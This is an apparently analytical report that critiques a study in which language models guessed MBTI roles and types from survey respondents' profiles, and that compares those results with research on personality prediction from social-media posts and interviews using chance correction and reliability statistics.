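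Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of real personality information may limit how far their findings apply, and they hope that future surveys will measure personality. Some of their wording is more confident. They call the model-made labels "oracle" personalities, and the caption of one results table refers to "accurate personality". By "oracle" they mean a best case for simulating the survey, because the labels were made with access to the answers that MARK was trying to predict. A label that helps a program reproduce someone's answers is not necessarily that person's personality type.

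The worked example doesn't include the homemaker's model-made label, so it is not clear whether ISFJ would even have counted as correct.

### Which groups the paper means by "role"

The paper's main text doesn't name the roles, and the labelling prompt has only a placeholder where the names of the roles or types would go. The roles are probably the Analysts, Diplomats, Sentinels and Explorers of 16Personalities. The main evidence is that 16Personalities calls these four groups of types "roles", while "role" is not a standard term in the official MBTI.

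If the paper had grouped the types differently, the type accuracies would stay the same, but the role accuracies would mean something different. For instance, grouping the types by their two middle letters also gives four groups of four, but it puts ISFJ with ISFP instead of with ISTJ.

### Accuracy in each cluster

Liu and colleagues sorted the respondents into demographic clusters using k-means, an algorithm that groups people with similar characteristics. A standard check suggested that 20 clusters would fit the data best. The homemaker represented a mostly female, middle-aged cluster. The team scored personality guesses for 20 Americans in each cluster, 400 people in all.

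The study compared roles with types for two Chinese models, GLM-4-air from Zhipu AI and Doubao-1.5-pro from ByteDance. GLM-4-air matched Gemini's role for 280 people and Gemini's type for 59. Doubao matched the role for 281 and the type for 125. GPT-4o, the model in the worked example, has no such scores because the experiments had a budget of $1,000, so the team ran it only on the most typical member of each cluster.

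The two models had the same average accuracy on roles, but the distribution across clusters was very different. This table counts the clusters at each level of accuracy.

| Accuracy within a cluster | GLM-4-air, role | Doubao, role | GLM-4-air, type | Doubao, type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| 5% to 30% | 0 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| 50% to 95% | 20 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 11 | 0 | 3 |

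GLM-4-air's role accuracy ranged from 50% to 90% across clusters, and its type accuracy from 5% to 30%. Chance is enough to explain this variation, though Liu and colleagues take the variation between clusters as a sign that a model's ability to predict personality depends on the demographic group. If GLM-4-air had the same 70% chance of getting the role right for everyone, the scores of clusters of 20 people would still have a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. The actual standard deviation is 8 points. For types, the expected and actual standard deviations are both about 8 points.

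Luck can't explain Doubao's scores. Doubao got all 20 roles right in 11 of the 20 clusters and all 20 wrong in four. A model with a 70% chance of being right about each person would get every role in a cluster correct about once in 1,250 tries, and every role wrong less than once in 28 billion.

The most likely explanation is that Doubao gave nearly everyone in a cluster the same type, though this is an inference and the paper does not report it. The members of a cluster have similar profiles, and the paper's abstract describes this step as "group-level personality prediction". In that case Doubao made about 20 guesses, one per cluster, and each was right or wrong for almost the whole group. GLM-4-air seems to have varied its answers more, since its role was right for 65% to 90% of people in the 11 clusters where Doubao's was always right.

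The same inference casts doubt on the labels. If Doubao named a single type in a cluster and was right about all 20 people, Gemini must have given all 20 the same label. This would have happened in three clusters, and for 19 of the 20 people in a fourth. Gemini's labels were supposed to reflect each person's own answers, and 20 real people would almost never share one of sixteen types. The labels may have captured what a demographic group had in common and missed most of the differences between its members. It is much harder to believe that Doubao identified 20 different personalities without a mistake in some clusters and got all 20 wrong in others.

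In each of four clusters, Doubao got the role right for all 20 people and the type wrong for all 20. Getting the same letter wrong for everyone is enough to cause this. For example, if everyone in a cluster were labeled ISTJ and Doubao always answered ISFJ, it would score 100% on roles and 0% on types.

Doubao's average type accuracy of 31% also depends on very few clusters, with seven of the 20 supplying 122 of its 125 correct types. GLM-4-air had the higher type accuracy in the other 13, even though its overall average was half of Doubao's. If each cluster counts as one observation, Doubao's type accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between about 11% and 51%, and its role accuracy between about 50% and 90%. The data are therefore too limited to show that Doubao predicts types better than GLM-4-air.

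The table of accuracies and the description of the labelling do not show how common each role and type was among Gemini's labels, so readers cannot work out the chance level. If Gemini had labelled most respondents as Sentinels, a program that always answered "Sentinel" could have matched or beaten the 70%.

### Newer models

Newer models have since surpassed all those in the experiment. GLM-4-air, Doubao-1.5-pro, GPT-4o and Gemini-2-pro date from 2024 and early 2025. Liu and colleagues also tried small open models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family, but these had trouble following MARK's long instructions. Current models would probably follow them easily.

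No one seems to have published a rerun of the role and type test on newer models. *Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents MARK again as one of four parts of a platform for checking the values of AI systems. The paper describes MARK's accuracy in simulating surveys and the explanations it gives, and treats personality prediction as one of MARK's stages. Pi and colleagues cite MARK as a method for simulating respondents, but they instead train models on how the answers of whole demographic groups changed between survey rounds.

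*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* is the closest thing to a repeat of the study, though it did not ask for personality types. It put 101 questions drawn from the World Values Survey to four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared their answers with those of real people in 13 combinations of language and country. Mentioning a country in the prompt often changed the answers a great deal, but not always toward what people there had said. Newer models still don't reliably predict someone's views better when given a fact about that person's background.

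Rerunning MARK with a newer model could raise or lower its agreement with Gemini's labels, and replacing Gemini with a newer model would probably change the labels. Neither change would show how often the guesses are right about real people, because that would require the respondents to take a personality test.

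## Why a broader label is easier to get right

GLM-4-air and Doubao each matched Gemini's role label for about 70% of people, but they matched its type label for only 15% and 31%, respectively. Some of this gap would exist even if the models judged all four letters equally well, because there are fewer ways to get a role wrong. The rest depends on how much a profile can reveal, how stable types are and how Gemini chose its labels. Liu and colleagues report the accuracies without separating these causes. The estimates below are this report's own calculations from the paper's counts and published MBTI data, and they rest on simplifying assumptions.

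### Merging types into roles

Each type belongs to exactly one role, so a guess that gets the type right also gets the role right. Role accuracy therefore can't be lower than type accuracy.

This argument doesn't depend on psychology. It holds for any way of grouping the types, as long as a person's type determines their role, as it does in MARK. Suppose the sixteen types were split at random into four groups of four. Of the 15 wrong answers for any person, 3 would be in the same group as the right one, so a wrong guess would land in the right group 20% of the time on average. GLM-4-air's average accuracy would rise from 15% for types to about 32% for groups, and Doubao's from 31% to 45%, with no change in either model's predictions.

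Both models did much better than that on the actual roles. When GLM-4-air got the type wrong, it picked a type from the right role 65% of the time, and Doubao did so 57% of the time. The models' guesses and Gemini's labels clearly overlap at the level of roles, though the overlap could come from a stereotype that all three models learned.

### Correcting for chance

A guesser is right about 25% of four equally common roles and 6.25% of sixteen equally common types, so the raw accuracies are not on the same footing. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect record scores 1:

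κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *a* is the accuracy and *c* is the chance level. For roles, κ is (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60. Liu and colleagues use κ for the simulated survey answers but not for the personality guesses.

| Model | Label | Accuracy | Chance level | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-air | Role | 70% | 25% | 0.60 |
| Doubao | Role | 70% | 25% | 0.60 |
| GLM-4-air | Type | 15% | 6.25% | 0.09 |
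| Doubao | Type | 31% | 6.25% | 0.27 |

The models got 60% of the way from guessing to a perfect score on roles. GLM-4-air got 9% of the way on types, and Doubao got 27%. Most of the gap between roles and types therefore remains after correcting for chance, at least if the categories are equally common.

If the categories aren't equally common, the chance level goes up. It equals each category's share of the labels times its share of the guesses, summed over all categories. A model that gives everyone the same answer has an accuracy equal to that answer's share of the labels, and its kappa is always 0.

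Among people who have taken the official test, the roles are only moderately uneven. Schaubhut, Herk and Thompson (2009), in *MBTI Form M Manual Supplement*, list the types of 8,836 adults who took it online. Adding up their counts gives these shares:

| Role | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Sentinels (SJ) | 34% |
| Analysts (NT) | 27% |
| Diplomats (NF) | 23% |
| Explorers (SP) | 16% |

Calling everyone a Sentinel would be right for 34% of this group. Calling everyone an ISTJ, the most common type, would be right for 12.6%, not far below GLM-4-air's 15%. The sample was mostly full-time workers and had a smaller share of S types than the American population, so calling everyone a Sentinel would probably do somewhat better in a national survey, though still well short of 70%.

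Labels from other sources can be much more lopsided. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Understand You Better?*, examined three widely used collections of social media posts whose writers had stated their type. N types made up 78%, 86% and 88% of the people in the three test sets, so a program that always answered N would appear to predict S/N well on all three.

Gemini's labels may be just as lopsided, since Gemini worked from Americans' answers to the same set of questions, and many Americans agree about things like the importance of family. If 84% of the labels had an S and 84% of those had a J, Sentinels would make up 70% of the labels. A model that called everyone a Sentinel would then score 70% on roles with a kappa of 0. A less extreme mix would have a smaller effect. If one role made up 70% of both the labels and the guesses, and the other three made up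 10% each, the chance level would be 52%, and an accuracy of 70% would have a kappa of 0.38 instead of 0.60.

In a cluster where Gemini gave everyone the same role, a model that always gave the same answer would score either 0% or 100%. This pattern fits most of Doubao's results but not GLM-4-air's.

### How errors multiply

A model must get two letters right to predict a role and all four to predict a type. If it gets each letter right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, it predicts the role correctly with probability *p*² and the type with probability *p*⁴.

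| Accuracy on each letter | Role accuracy | Type accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 25% | 6% |
| 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 70% | 49% | 24% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% |

A model that gets about 80% of letters right can still get most types wrong, because a type is correct only when all four of its letters are.

In this model, type accuracy is always the square of role accuracy. A role accuracy of 70% implies that *p* is about .84 and that type accuracy should be 49%, a drop of 21 percentage points. The actual drop was 55 points for GLM-4-air and 39 for Doubao, so the multiplication of errors explains roughly two fifths of GLM-4-air's gap and a little over half of Doubao's. Similarly, GLM-4-air's type accuracy of 15% implies a *p* of .62 and a role accuracy of 38%, but its actual role accuracy was 70%.

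The assumption that the letters are unrelated is mostly reasonable. Ross and Stricker (1962), in *The Intercorrelations and Reliability of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator Scales*, found that E/I, S/N and T/F were independent of one another among high school and college students. J/P, however, is related to S/N. In Schaubhut and colleagues' sample, 50% of people were S types and 53% were J types. If the letters were unrelated, 26.5% would be SJ, but 34% were. A model can use this relationship to improve its guess at J/P from its guess at S/N, which would raise its role accuracy a little above *p*². This would also raise type accuracy, so it can't explain why type accuracy was so low.

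### Choosing a type within the right role

Type accuracy within role shows more directly what went wrong. Among the 280 people whose role GLM-4-air got right, it also got the type right for 59, or 21%. Picking at random from the four types in each role would have been right 25% of the time, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. If all four letters had been equally easy to predict, GLM-4-air would have got 70% of these types right.

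GLM-4-air seems to have had useful information about the two letters that define the roles and none about the other two. A model that gets 84% of the role letters right and guesses the others at random would get 70% of the roles and 17.5% of the types right, close to what GLM-4-air achieved.

Among the 281 people whose role Doubao got right, it also got the type right for 125, or 44%. This rate was 95% in the seven clusters that supplied nearly all its correct types and 2% in the other 13. Neither a single level of skill at judging types nor random guessing would produce both numbers.

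### Which letters a profile could reveal

A list of facts about someone's life may be more informative about the letters that define a role than about E/I, at least for Sentinels.

Schaubhut and colleagues compared the official test with several other questionnaires. In one sample of 185 people, those who described themselves as outgoing or talkative tended to be E types, with correlations of about .6. People who described themselves as conventional tended to be S types (.35), and those who described themselves as organised tended to be J types (.51). In another sample, 1,460 adults took a questionnaire with a scale for accepting rules and favouring social norms. Scores on that scale correlated .54 with J and .28 with S, but only .15 with E.

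Marriage, church membership and a steady job may suggest a conventional outlook, which points towards S and J. A profile contains no comparable clue about how talkative someone is.

These hints can't be very strong, though. The correlations above are between two questionnaires that the same person filled in, and a fact such as marital status is a much less direct sign of someone's outlook. Occupation is also a weak guide to an individual's personality. The Myers-Briggs Company cites a study of 178,087 people in 315 occupations, which found that people in jobs with serious consequences for others have more similar personalities than people in other jobs. Other researchers have found that the mix of types within a profession is close to the mix in a random sample. Even if the first finding is right, most jobs contain people of every type.

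A real difference in signal could therefore explain why GLM-4-air did better on the role letters than on the others, but it explains much less convincingly how a model could get 84% of the role letters right.

### People near the middle of a scale

Even a perfect judge of personality would sometimes disagree with a test, because many people score close to the cutoff between two letters.

The size of this effect depends on how closely people's scores agree when they take the test twice. The percentages below assume a correlation of .83, about the middle of the publisher's figures, with normally distributed scores and a cut at the median. Someone whose first score is a tenth of a standard deviation from the cut has a 44% chance of getting the other letter the second time, compared with 7% for someone one standard deviation away. About 38% of people score within half a standard deviation of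 the cut, and they account for nearly three quarters of the letters that change.

Schaubhut and colleagues found the same pattern when people checked their own results. The 8,836 adults read about the theory, saw the type the test had given them, and decided which type fitted them best. About 73% kept all four letters, and another 18% changed one. The test also rates how clear each preference is, from 1 to 30. Clarity averaged 12 to 15 for letters that people kept and 6.5 to 8 for letters they changed. The 73% is probably too high, because people had already seen the test's answer and may have been inclined to accept it.

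Participants changed the S/N letter most often (12% of them did) and the E/I letter least often (7%). Sorting people into roles therefore leaves out E/I, the letter they are surest about, and keeps S/N, the one they doubt most. If broad groups are easier to predict, the reliability of their letters doesn't explain why.

### How often the type changes on a second test

Critics and defenders of the MBTI agree that only about half of people get the same four-letter type when they retake the test. The Myers-Briggs Company adds that about 90% keep at least three letters. *A Critique of The Myers Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)* quotes the critic David Pittenger, who wrote in 1993 that up to half of people got a different type after as little as five weeks. EBSCO's encyclopedia article *Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)* cites a 1996 study in which 50% of people kept their type when retested within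 nine months, and 36% did after longer gaps.

Those last two figures let us check the rule that errors multiply. On the version of the test in use at the time, about 83% of single letters stayed the same when people retook it within nine months, and about 75% did after a longer gap. Raising these to the fourth power predicts that 47% and 32% of people would keep their whole type, slightly below the actual 50% and 36%. The rule seems to slightly underestimate how many people keep their type, probably because some people have clear preferences on every scale and others on hardly any.

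Older retest correlations were lower than the company's current ones. Schaubhut and colleagues retested 409 people after intervals ranging from less than a week to more than four years, and found correlations of .67 to .73 across the whole group. The company's website describes the study as a four-year test with correlations of .57 to .81, but the .81 came from people who retook the test within three weeks, and the .57 from people who waited six to twelve months. Independent evidence on this version of the test is scarce, although the Myers & Briggs Foundation says that the review by Erford and colleagues missed several retest studies from the early 2000s.

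If half of people keep all four letters, each letter has a stability of about .84 under the *p*⁴ rule. At that rate, 88% of people would keep at least three letters, close to the 90% that the company reports, and about 71% would keep their role.

GLM-4-air and Doubao matched Gemini's roles at almost exactly that rate. If the 70% is taken at face value, a model can predict someone's role from their age, job and religion as well as the person's own earlier test result can. That claim needs a test on real people before it can be believed. The results for single types make it less plausible, because people retaking the test would get the same type about half the time, while the models matched Gemini's types only 15% and 31% of the time.

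Test instability can't directly explain the low type scores, since Liu and colleagues' respondents never took a test. It only affects studies that use self-report labels.

Labels from social media can also be unreliable. Li and colleagues had three trained annotators, guided by psychologists, read posts by 286 people and judge each of the four letters of their types. Li and colleagues concluded that about 30% of the data had incorrect labels. Some of those writers may have had the wrong type in their profile, but others may post in a way that doesn't match their personality. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, with a multi-rater kappa between 0.46 and 0.55.

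### Labels that turn on small differences

The way Gemini picked a type within a role caused another kind of error. Types within a role share two letters, so their expected answers to many survey questions must be nearly the same.

Suppose Gemini estimates that 94% of ESFJs and 93% of ISFJs would call family very important. Its estimates would surely vary by a few points if someone asked it again. If each estimate had a standard deviation of 3 points, ISFJs would get the higher estimate about 41% of the time. If the true difference were 10 points, that would happen about 1% of the time. But each respondent answered about 257 questions, so random errors in the estimates should largely cancel out.

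A consistent bias would add up over many questions. If Gemini rated ESFJs a point or two higher than ISFJs on each one, it would label almost every Sentinel an ESFJ, whatever they were like. The survey asks mostly about subjects such as family, religion, politics and trust, where few answers depend on how outgoing a person is. The choice between E and I could therefore rest almost entirely on this bias.

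Such a bias may also explain Doubao's split between 95% and 2%, depending on whether Doubao happened to favour the same type as Gemini in a cluster.

If Gemini's choice of type within a role is close to arbitrary, no model can do well on types by understanding people better. A model that got every role right but could not predict which of the role's four types Gemini chose would get about 25% of types right. With 70% of roles right, it would get about 17.5%. GLM-4-air's 15% could therefore mean either that it could not infer E/I and the other remaining letter, or that the labels for those letters were arbitrary.

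### From correlations to letters

Most studies of personality judgement report correlations, which can't be compared directly with the share of roles predicted correctly. The earlier formula for normally distributed scores split at the median, ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, allows the comparison.

The formula can be derived geometrically. If *X* is a person's self-reported score, a model's score that correlates *r* with it can be written as *Y* = *rX* + √(1 − *r*²)*Z*, where *Z* is random noise unrelated to *X*. If every person is a point on a graph with *X* on one axis and *Z* on the other, the points form a cloud that looks the same from every direction. The line *X* = 0 separates high from low self-reports, and the line *Y* = 0 separates high from low model scores. These lines cross at the center of the cloud at an angle of arccos(*r*). The letters disagree only for people in the two opposite wedges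 between the lines, who make up arccos(*r*)/π of the total. The letters match for the rest, a share of ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π.

If the model judges all four scales equally well and its errors are independent, squaring its accuracy on a single scale gives the role accuracy, and squaring the role accuracy gives the type accuracy.

| Correlation | Letter accuracy | Role accuracy | Type accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
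| .00 | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| .30 | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| .44 | 65% | 42% | 17% |
| .60 | 70% | 50% | 25% |
| .75 | 77% | 59% | 35% |
| .87 | 84% | 70% | 49% |

The correlation of .30 is typical of models that read social media posts, and the best-performing chatbot reached .44 after questioning people about themselves. A correlation of .30 is well above chance in a large group but not much use for sorting individuals. Even for a clear extravert, one standard deviation above the median, a model with this correlation would choose E only 62% of the time.

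The retest figures allow a rough check of the formula, which converts The Myers-Briggs Company's correlations of .81 to .86 into letter agreements of 80% to 83%. Multiplying the agreements for the four letters gives a prediction that 43% of people would keep their type, while the company reports about half. The estimates in the table may therefore be somewhat low, but not by enough to close the gap between 36% and 70%.

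The table is probably too optimistic for models that estimate the Big Five, because even an accurate estimate of a trait doesn't convert perfectly into a letter. A pooled analysis of 2,243 people, cited by The Myers-Briggs Company, found correlations of .79 between E/I and extraversion, .65 between S/N and openness, .53 between J/P and conscientiousness, and .42 between T/F and agreeableness. If a model's scores correlated .30 with each trait and had no other connection to the letters, they would correlate only about .20 with S/N (.30 × .65) and .13 with T/F. The model would get roughly 30% of roles and 10% of types right, hardly better than guessing.

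Reaching 70% accuracy on roles requires a correlation of about .87 on each letter that determines the role. That is higher than the correlation between two sittings of the official test. It is about as high as models achieved on the HEXACO questionnaire when they were given a detailed description generated from the person's own answers, whereas Liu and colleagues' models had only a short list of circumstances to work from.

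The figure of .87 depends on errors being independent, but a lower minimum holds without that assumption. A role can't be right unless its S/N letter is right, so a model that gets 70% of roles correct must get at least 70% of S/N letters correct. With the cut at the median, that requires a correlation of at least .59 on S/N, even if the model never gets the role's other letter wrong. This is still well above the average correlation in any of the studies where a zero-shot model read people's own words.

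That leaves two main explanations for the 70%. The cut may have been far from the median, so that most labels were the same and a high score took little or no skill. Or the models may have agreed with one another because they shared assumptions about which kinds of people hold which opinions.

Two models can agree this closely without being right. When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the extraversion of Italian Facebook users, their ratings had a correlation of .83 with each other but only about .21 with the users' self-reports. If the correlations were the same for all four letters, the two models would agree with each other on about 66% of the roles, but each would match the users' own roles only about 33% of the time. Agreement was easier for these two models than for Gemini and the models in MARK because they were reading the same posts.

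## Evidence from people who took a personality test

Testing whether roles are easier to predict than types requires labels that come from people. Some are MBTI types that people state online, usually after a free test, and others are Big Five scores from questionnaires completed for a study. With both kinds of label, models tend to do a little better on broad categories than on narrow ones. This advantage is far smaller than the drop from 70% to 15%, and part of it appears even when a program ignores the text.

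### Roles and types on people's own labels

Most research on MBTI types and text relies on the same few collections of posts. The full PersonalityCafe collection covers 8,675 forum members, PANDORA covers 9,067 Reddit users, and another covers 1,500 Twitter users.

In *Personality Detection and Analysis using Twitter Data*, Datta, Chakraborty and Mukherjee (2023) predicted the four roles from a much larger Twitter collection. They searched for links to 16Personalities and found 56,130 people who had shared either their own test result or the page that describes a type. Their predictions used up to 3,200 tweets from each person, along with the profile description, hashtags and follower counts.

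The best program from Datta and colleagues put 47% of people in the right role. The test group had about 1,000 people from each role, so kappa is 0.29, about half the estimate for GLM-4-air and Doubao, even though thousands of tweets should reveal more about someone's personality than a short profile. Datta and colleagues used older, simpler methods that turned the text into numbers and passed them to a standard classifier, so a current model might do better on the same tweets. Even so, the lower score makes it less likely that the 70% for GLM-4-air and Doubao reflects a real ability to infer people's roles.

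The tweets give some support to guessing a person's role from their profile. Some job titles were much more common in one role than in the others, such as "surgeon" and "dentist" among Sentinels and "novelist" and "campaigner" among Diplomats. But such clues are often misleading. The best program correctly labelled an actress as an Explorer, but also gave that label to an actor turned politician who had tested as a Diplomat.

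Datta and colleagues report accuracy on roles but not on types, and the studies of types do the reverse. Kong and Sokolova set out to study the roles but give results only for single letters and full types. On their 10,086 Reddit posts, the best program for all sixteen types got 58% exactly right, compared with 8% for always guessing the most common type. The 60% and 59% they highlight come from easier versions of the task, one without any S types and one without the types that had the fewest posts.

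The study also included one direct test of broad against narrow categories. Merging the sixteen types into eight groups by ignoring the S/N letter raised the share of exact matches by only about four percentage points, from 58.4% to 62.5%.

The gain was small because the program's mistakes clustered in the same posts. It got 81.4% of single letters right. If its errors had been independent, it would have got 44% of types right (0.814⁴), but it got 58%. It could infer all four letters from some posts but very little from others.

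Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Alignment in Personality Reasoning*, got similar results with a program called ProtoMBTI. For each new post, it retrieves the most similar posts from a bank of examples with known types, and a language model then chooses the type. On the forum collection, the best version got 85% of letters and 71% of types right. It would have got 53% of types right if its errors on the four letters had been independent. If both scores come from the same guesses, the wrong types had an average of 2.1 wrong letters each, the same as if they had been picked at random from the fifteen wrong types.

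ProtoMBTI therefore seems either to identify a type exactly or to miss it completely. If its wrong guesses were random, a fifth of them would land in the right role, and its role accuracy would be about 77%, only six points above its type accuracy. The gap for GLM-4-air is 55 points. A large gap appears only when a model gets the role letters right and the remaining letters wrong.

| Study | Collection | Role accuracy | Type accuracy | Always naming the most common category |
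|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Twitter, equal numbers per role | 47% | not reported | 25% |
| Kong and Sokolova | Reddit boards | not reported | 58% | 8% |
| Kong and Sokolova | Forum | not reported | 37% | 23% |
| Li and colleagues (ProtoMBTI) | Forum | not reported | 71% | about 23% |
| Li and colleagues (ProtoMBTI) | PANDORA | not reported | 60% | not reported |

*From Post To Personality* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports even better results for single letters. Its program, PostToPersonality, also looks up similar posts with known types before a language model predicts the type. On the forum collection, it got 93% of people right on E/I, 95% on S/N, 93% on T/F and 89% on J/P. The paper gives no figures for roles or types, but to reach these letter scores the program must have got at least 70% of types and 76% of roles right.

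### What pushes the scores up

After training on both the forum collection and PANDORA, ProtoMBTI predicted the exact type of 92% of the PANDORA test group. Scores this high are suspicious because only about half of people get the same type when they retake the official test. A program that inferred personality from text would be unlikely to match a person's stated type much more often than that.

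One likely reason is that people on a personality forum talk about their types. In *Text speaks louder*, Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez (2025) used z-scores to find the words that best separate the two options for each letter of a type. A word's z-score measures how much its use differs between two groups compared with what chance would produce. The strongest words in the forum posts were the names of types, such as "ENFP", which scored 13.8 as a sign of extraversion, and "INFP", which scored 5.1 as a sign of introversion.

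They did the same for 2,479 student essays with Big Five labels, where the highest score for any word was 2.6. Many of the associations made sense. "Guitar" and "music" were associated with openness, "family" with agreeableness, "stressed" with neuroticism, and swearing with low agreeableness. Conscientiousness showed no clear pattern, and one of the strongest signs of a low score was "squirrel". These signals are weak, but they don't depend on people announcing their scores.

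Saeteros and colleagues then hid all the type names and letter codes in the forum posts. This affected only 1.6% of the words, and afterwards no type names appeared among the most predictive words. They concluded that bias in the forum collection makes its results less robust, and that researchers shouldn't compare its accuracy figures with those for the Big Five.

Li and colleagues had annotators check a sample from three collections for text that gives away the writer's personality. Besides type names, they found abbreviations for the mental functions and one writer who had posted a full set of Big Five scores. They put this kind of leakage at 31% for the forum collection, 17% for PANDORA and under 1% for Twitter.

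Ma and colleagues say they cleaned their forum posts by, for example, deleting links and special characters, but they don't mention removing type names. One of their sample users, an INTJ, writes about a time "before I knew I was an INTJ". PostToPersonality predicted INFP anyway, so it doesn't always use such clues. But logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up a weight for each word, predicted each letter correctly for 81% to 90% of people in the same data. Ma and colleagues credit the success of another simple method to ordinary vocabulary, such as "funny" and "relaxing" for F types, but type names could have contributed just as much. The Reddit boards that Kong and Sokolova used probably have the same problem, since a post on a board for INFJs is likely to mention INFJs.

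#### A lopsided mix of types

N types dominate all three collections, and the other letters are also uneven, which raises the chance level. This table uses Li and colleagues' counts for the three test groups.

| Letter pair | Forum | PANDORA | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| E/I | 77% I | 79% I | 63% I |
| S/N | 86% N | 88% N | 78% N |
| T/F | 55% F | 65% T | 57% F |
| J/P | 62% P | 58% P | 63% J |
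| Average letter accuracy from always giving the most common letters | 70% | 73% | 65% |

A program that labeled every forum member an INFP without reading their posts would get 70% of the letters right. ProtoMBTI's best average on PANDORA, before its training included the forum posts, was 71%, slightly lower than the score for labeling everyone an INTP. The two papers split the collection into training and test groups differently, so the mix of types in ProtoMBTI's test group may not be exactly the same.

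Kong and Sokolova's forum results show that a good score can mean little. Their program recognised only 2.4% of the extraverts, or about 19 out of 800, but it was still right about E/I for roughly 80% of people because most of them were introverts. It also labelled nearly everyone N, so its predictions differed mainly on T/F and J/P.

The F1 score shows this problem better than accuracy does, because it is low when a program misses most members of the rarer group. In Ma and colleagues' tests, a standard classifier had an accuracy of 90% on S/N but an F1 score of only 0.51. Mixing up the two measures can make a new method look better than it is. For example, one older method compared with ProtoMBTI scores 48% on S/N in the forum collection, where always answering N would be 86% accurate. The 48% is probably an F1 score rather than an accuracy.

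The comparison for full types is uneven too. ProtoMBTI's 71% is the share of full types it predicted correctly, but Li and colleagues got the best older method's 36% by multiplying its four letter scores together. The same multiplication gives 53% for ProtoMBTI, so its real lead is probably smaller than it appears.

#### Types that people claim

People can be unsure of their own type. Ma and colleagues present as a success a forum user whose label, ENTP, matched the program's guess. But in one post, the user seriously considered whether they were an ESTP instead. ENTP is an Analyst type and ESTP is an Explorer type, so even the broad label was in doubt. Some of Datta and colleagues' labels are even less reliable, because a person can share a link to a type's description without having taken the test.

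People may also come across differently from how they see themselves. In a sample of 286 people that Li and colleagues checked, 142 called themselves extraverts, while annotators who read their posts judged 160 to be extraverts. But someone who has adopted a type may start to write in ways that fit it, so a program could learn to predict what people call themselves without learning what type they would get on a test.

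ProtoMBTI also had an advantage in testing that it would not have in real use, where nobody could tell it which guesses were right. After each guess on the test group, it checked the true label and, if the guess was right, added the post to its bank of examples. Those labeled examples could then help it guess the types for later test posts.

### Labels with degrees

Li and colleagues tried to fix several of these problems with the MBTIBench dataset, which contains the 286 people described above. They picked up to six people of each type from each collection, so that rare types count as much as common ones. They deleted the leaks by hand, and their three annotators then judged the writers from the remaining text.

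The labels in MBTIBench are degrees instead of letters. For each pair of letters, three annotators each chose one of four marks. For extraversion and introversion, these were E+ (clear extravert), E− (slight extravert), I− (slight introvert) and I+ (clear introvert). An algorithm then combined the three marks. It starts with a rough guess at each person's true letter, uses the guesses to estimate how each annotator tends to use the marks, and uses those estimates to improve the guesses. It repeats the last two steps until the results stabilize.

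The score is a number from 0 to 1. Three marks of E+ gave an extraversion score of 1, while one E− and two I− gave 0.33. More people scored in the middle of the scale than at the ends, as they do on personality tests.

Li and colleagues asked six language models to predict these numbers, using four kinds of prompt. They compared the results with a program that gave everyone the group's average score. For each letter, the table shows the average error, in tenths of the scale, of the best of the 24 combinations of model and prompt.

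| Letter pair | Giving everyone the average | Best model and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| E/I | 2.29 | 2.10 |
| S/N | 2.31 | 2.23 |
| T/F | 2.43 | 1.99 |
| J/P | 2.59 | 2.60 |

The models could predict T/F to some degree and E/I slightly. They were barely better than the average on S/N, and none beat it on J/P. This makes the roles hard to predict, since each one depends on S/N and two also depend on J/P. A model with these abilities might distinguish some Analysts from Diplomats, but it would rarely identify whether someone belonged in either group. Roles are easier to predict only if their two letters can be inferred from the text.

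The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The labels come from people who read the posts, so they measure how a person comes across rather than how that person would score on a test. If anything, that should have helped the models, because the annotators, like the models, had only the posts.

### Big Five domains and facets on one scale

Big Five studies avoid most of these problems because participants fill in a questionnaire for the researchers and rarely write about their scores. Comparing broad groups with single types here means testing whether models predict a whole domain better than its facets.

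*FACET* (Arumugam, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) used life-story interviews with 1,332 people aged 55 to 64 from the St. Louis area. Each person had also filled in a questionnaire with eight questions for each of the thirty facets, or 48 per domain. A language model turned each transcript into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the researchers added counts of certain kinds of words, such as pronouns and emotion words. They then trained a smaller network to predict the six facets of a domain and combine them into a domain score, and tested it on 266 people whose data were not used in training.

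They report correlations for the domains but a different measure, AUC, for the facets. Researchers split people into a high and a low group on each facet, and AUC is the chance that the model scores a random person from the high group above a random person from the low group. Random guessing gives an AUC of .5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

Guessing gives an AUC of .5 and a correlation of 0, so the two measures are easy to misread side by side. For neuroticism, the average AUC of the facets was .605 and the correlation for the domain was .148. The difference between these numbers does not show a large advantage for the narrow traits, because .605 is only .105 above chance.

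The earlier formula for matching letters has a counterpart that converts one measure into the other, under the same assumptions:

AUC = ½ + (2/π) × arcsin(*r*/√2)

The last column below uses this formula to estimate the correlation for a typical facet.

| Domain | Correlation for the domain | Average AUC of its facets | Facet AUC as a correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .60 | .694 | .42 |
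| Conscientiousness | .43 | .664 | .36 |
| Extraversion | .40 | .660 | .35 |
| Agreeableness | .27 | .610 | .24 |
| Neuroticism | .15 | .605 | .23 |

When the results are converted to a common scale, four of the five domains are predicted better than their typical facet. The averages are .37 for domains and .32 for facets. The conversion is rough, and with only 266 people, the result for neuroticism could easily be due to chance.

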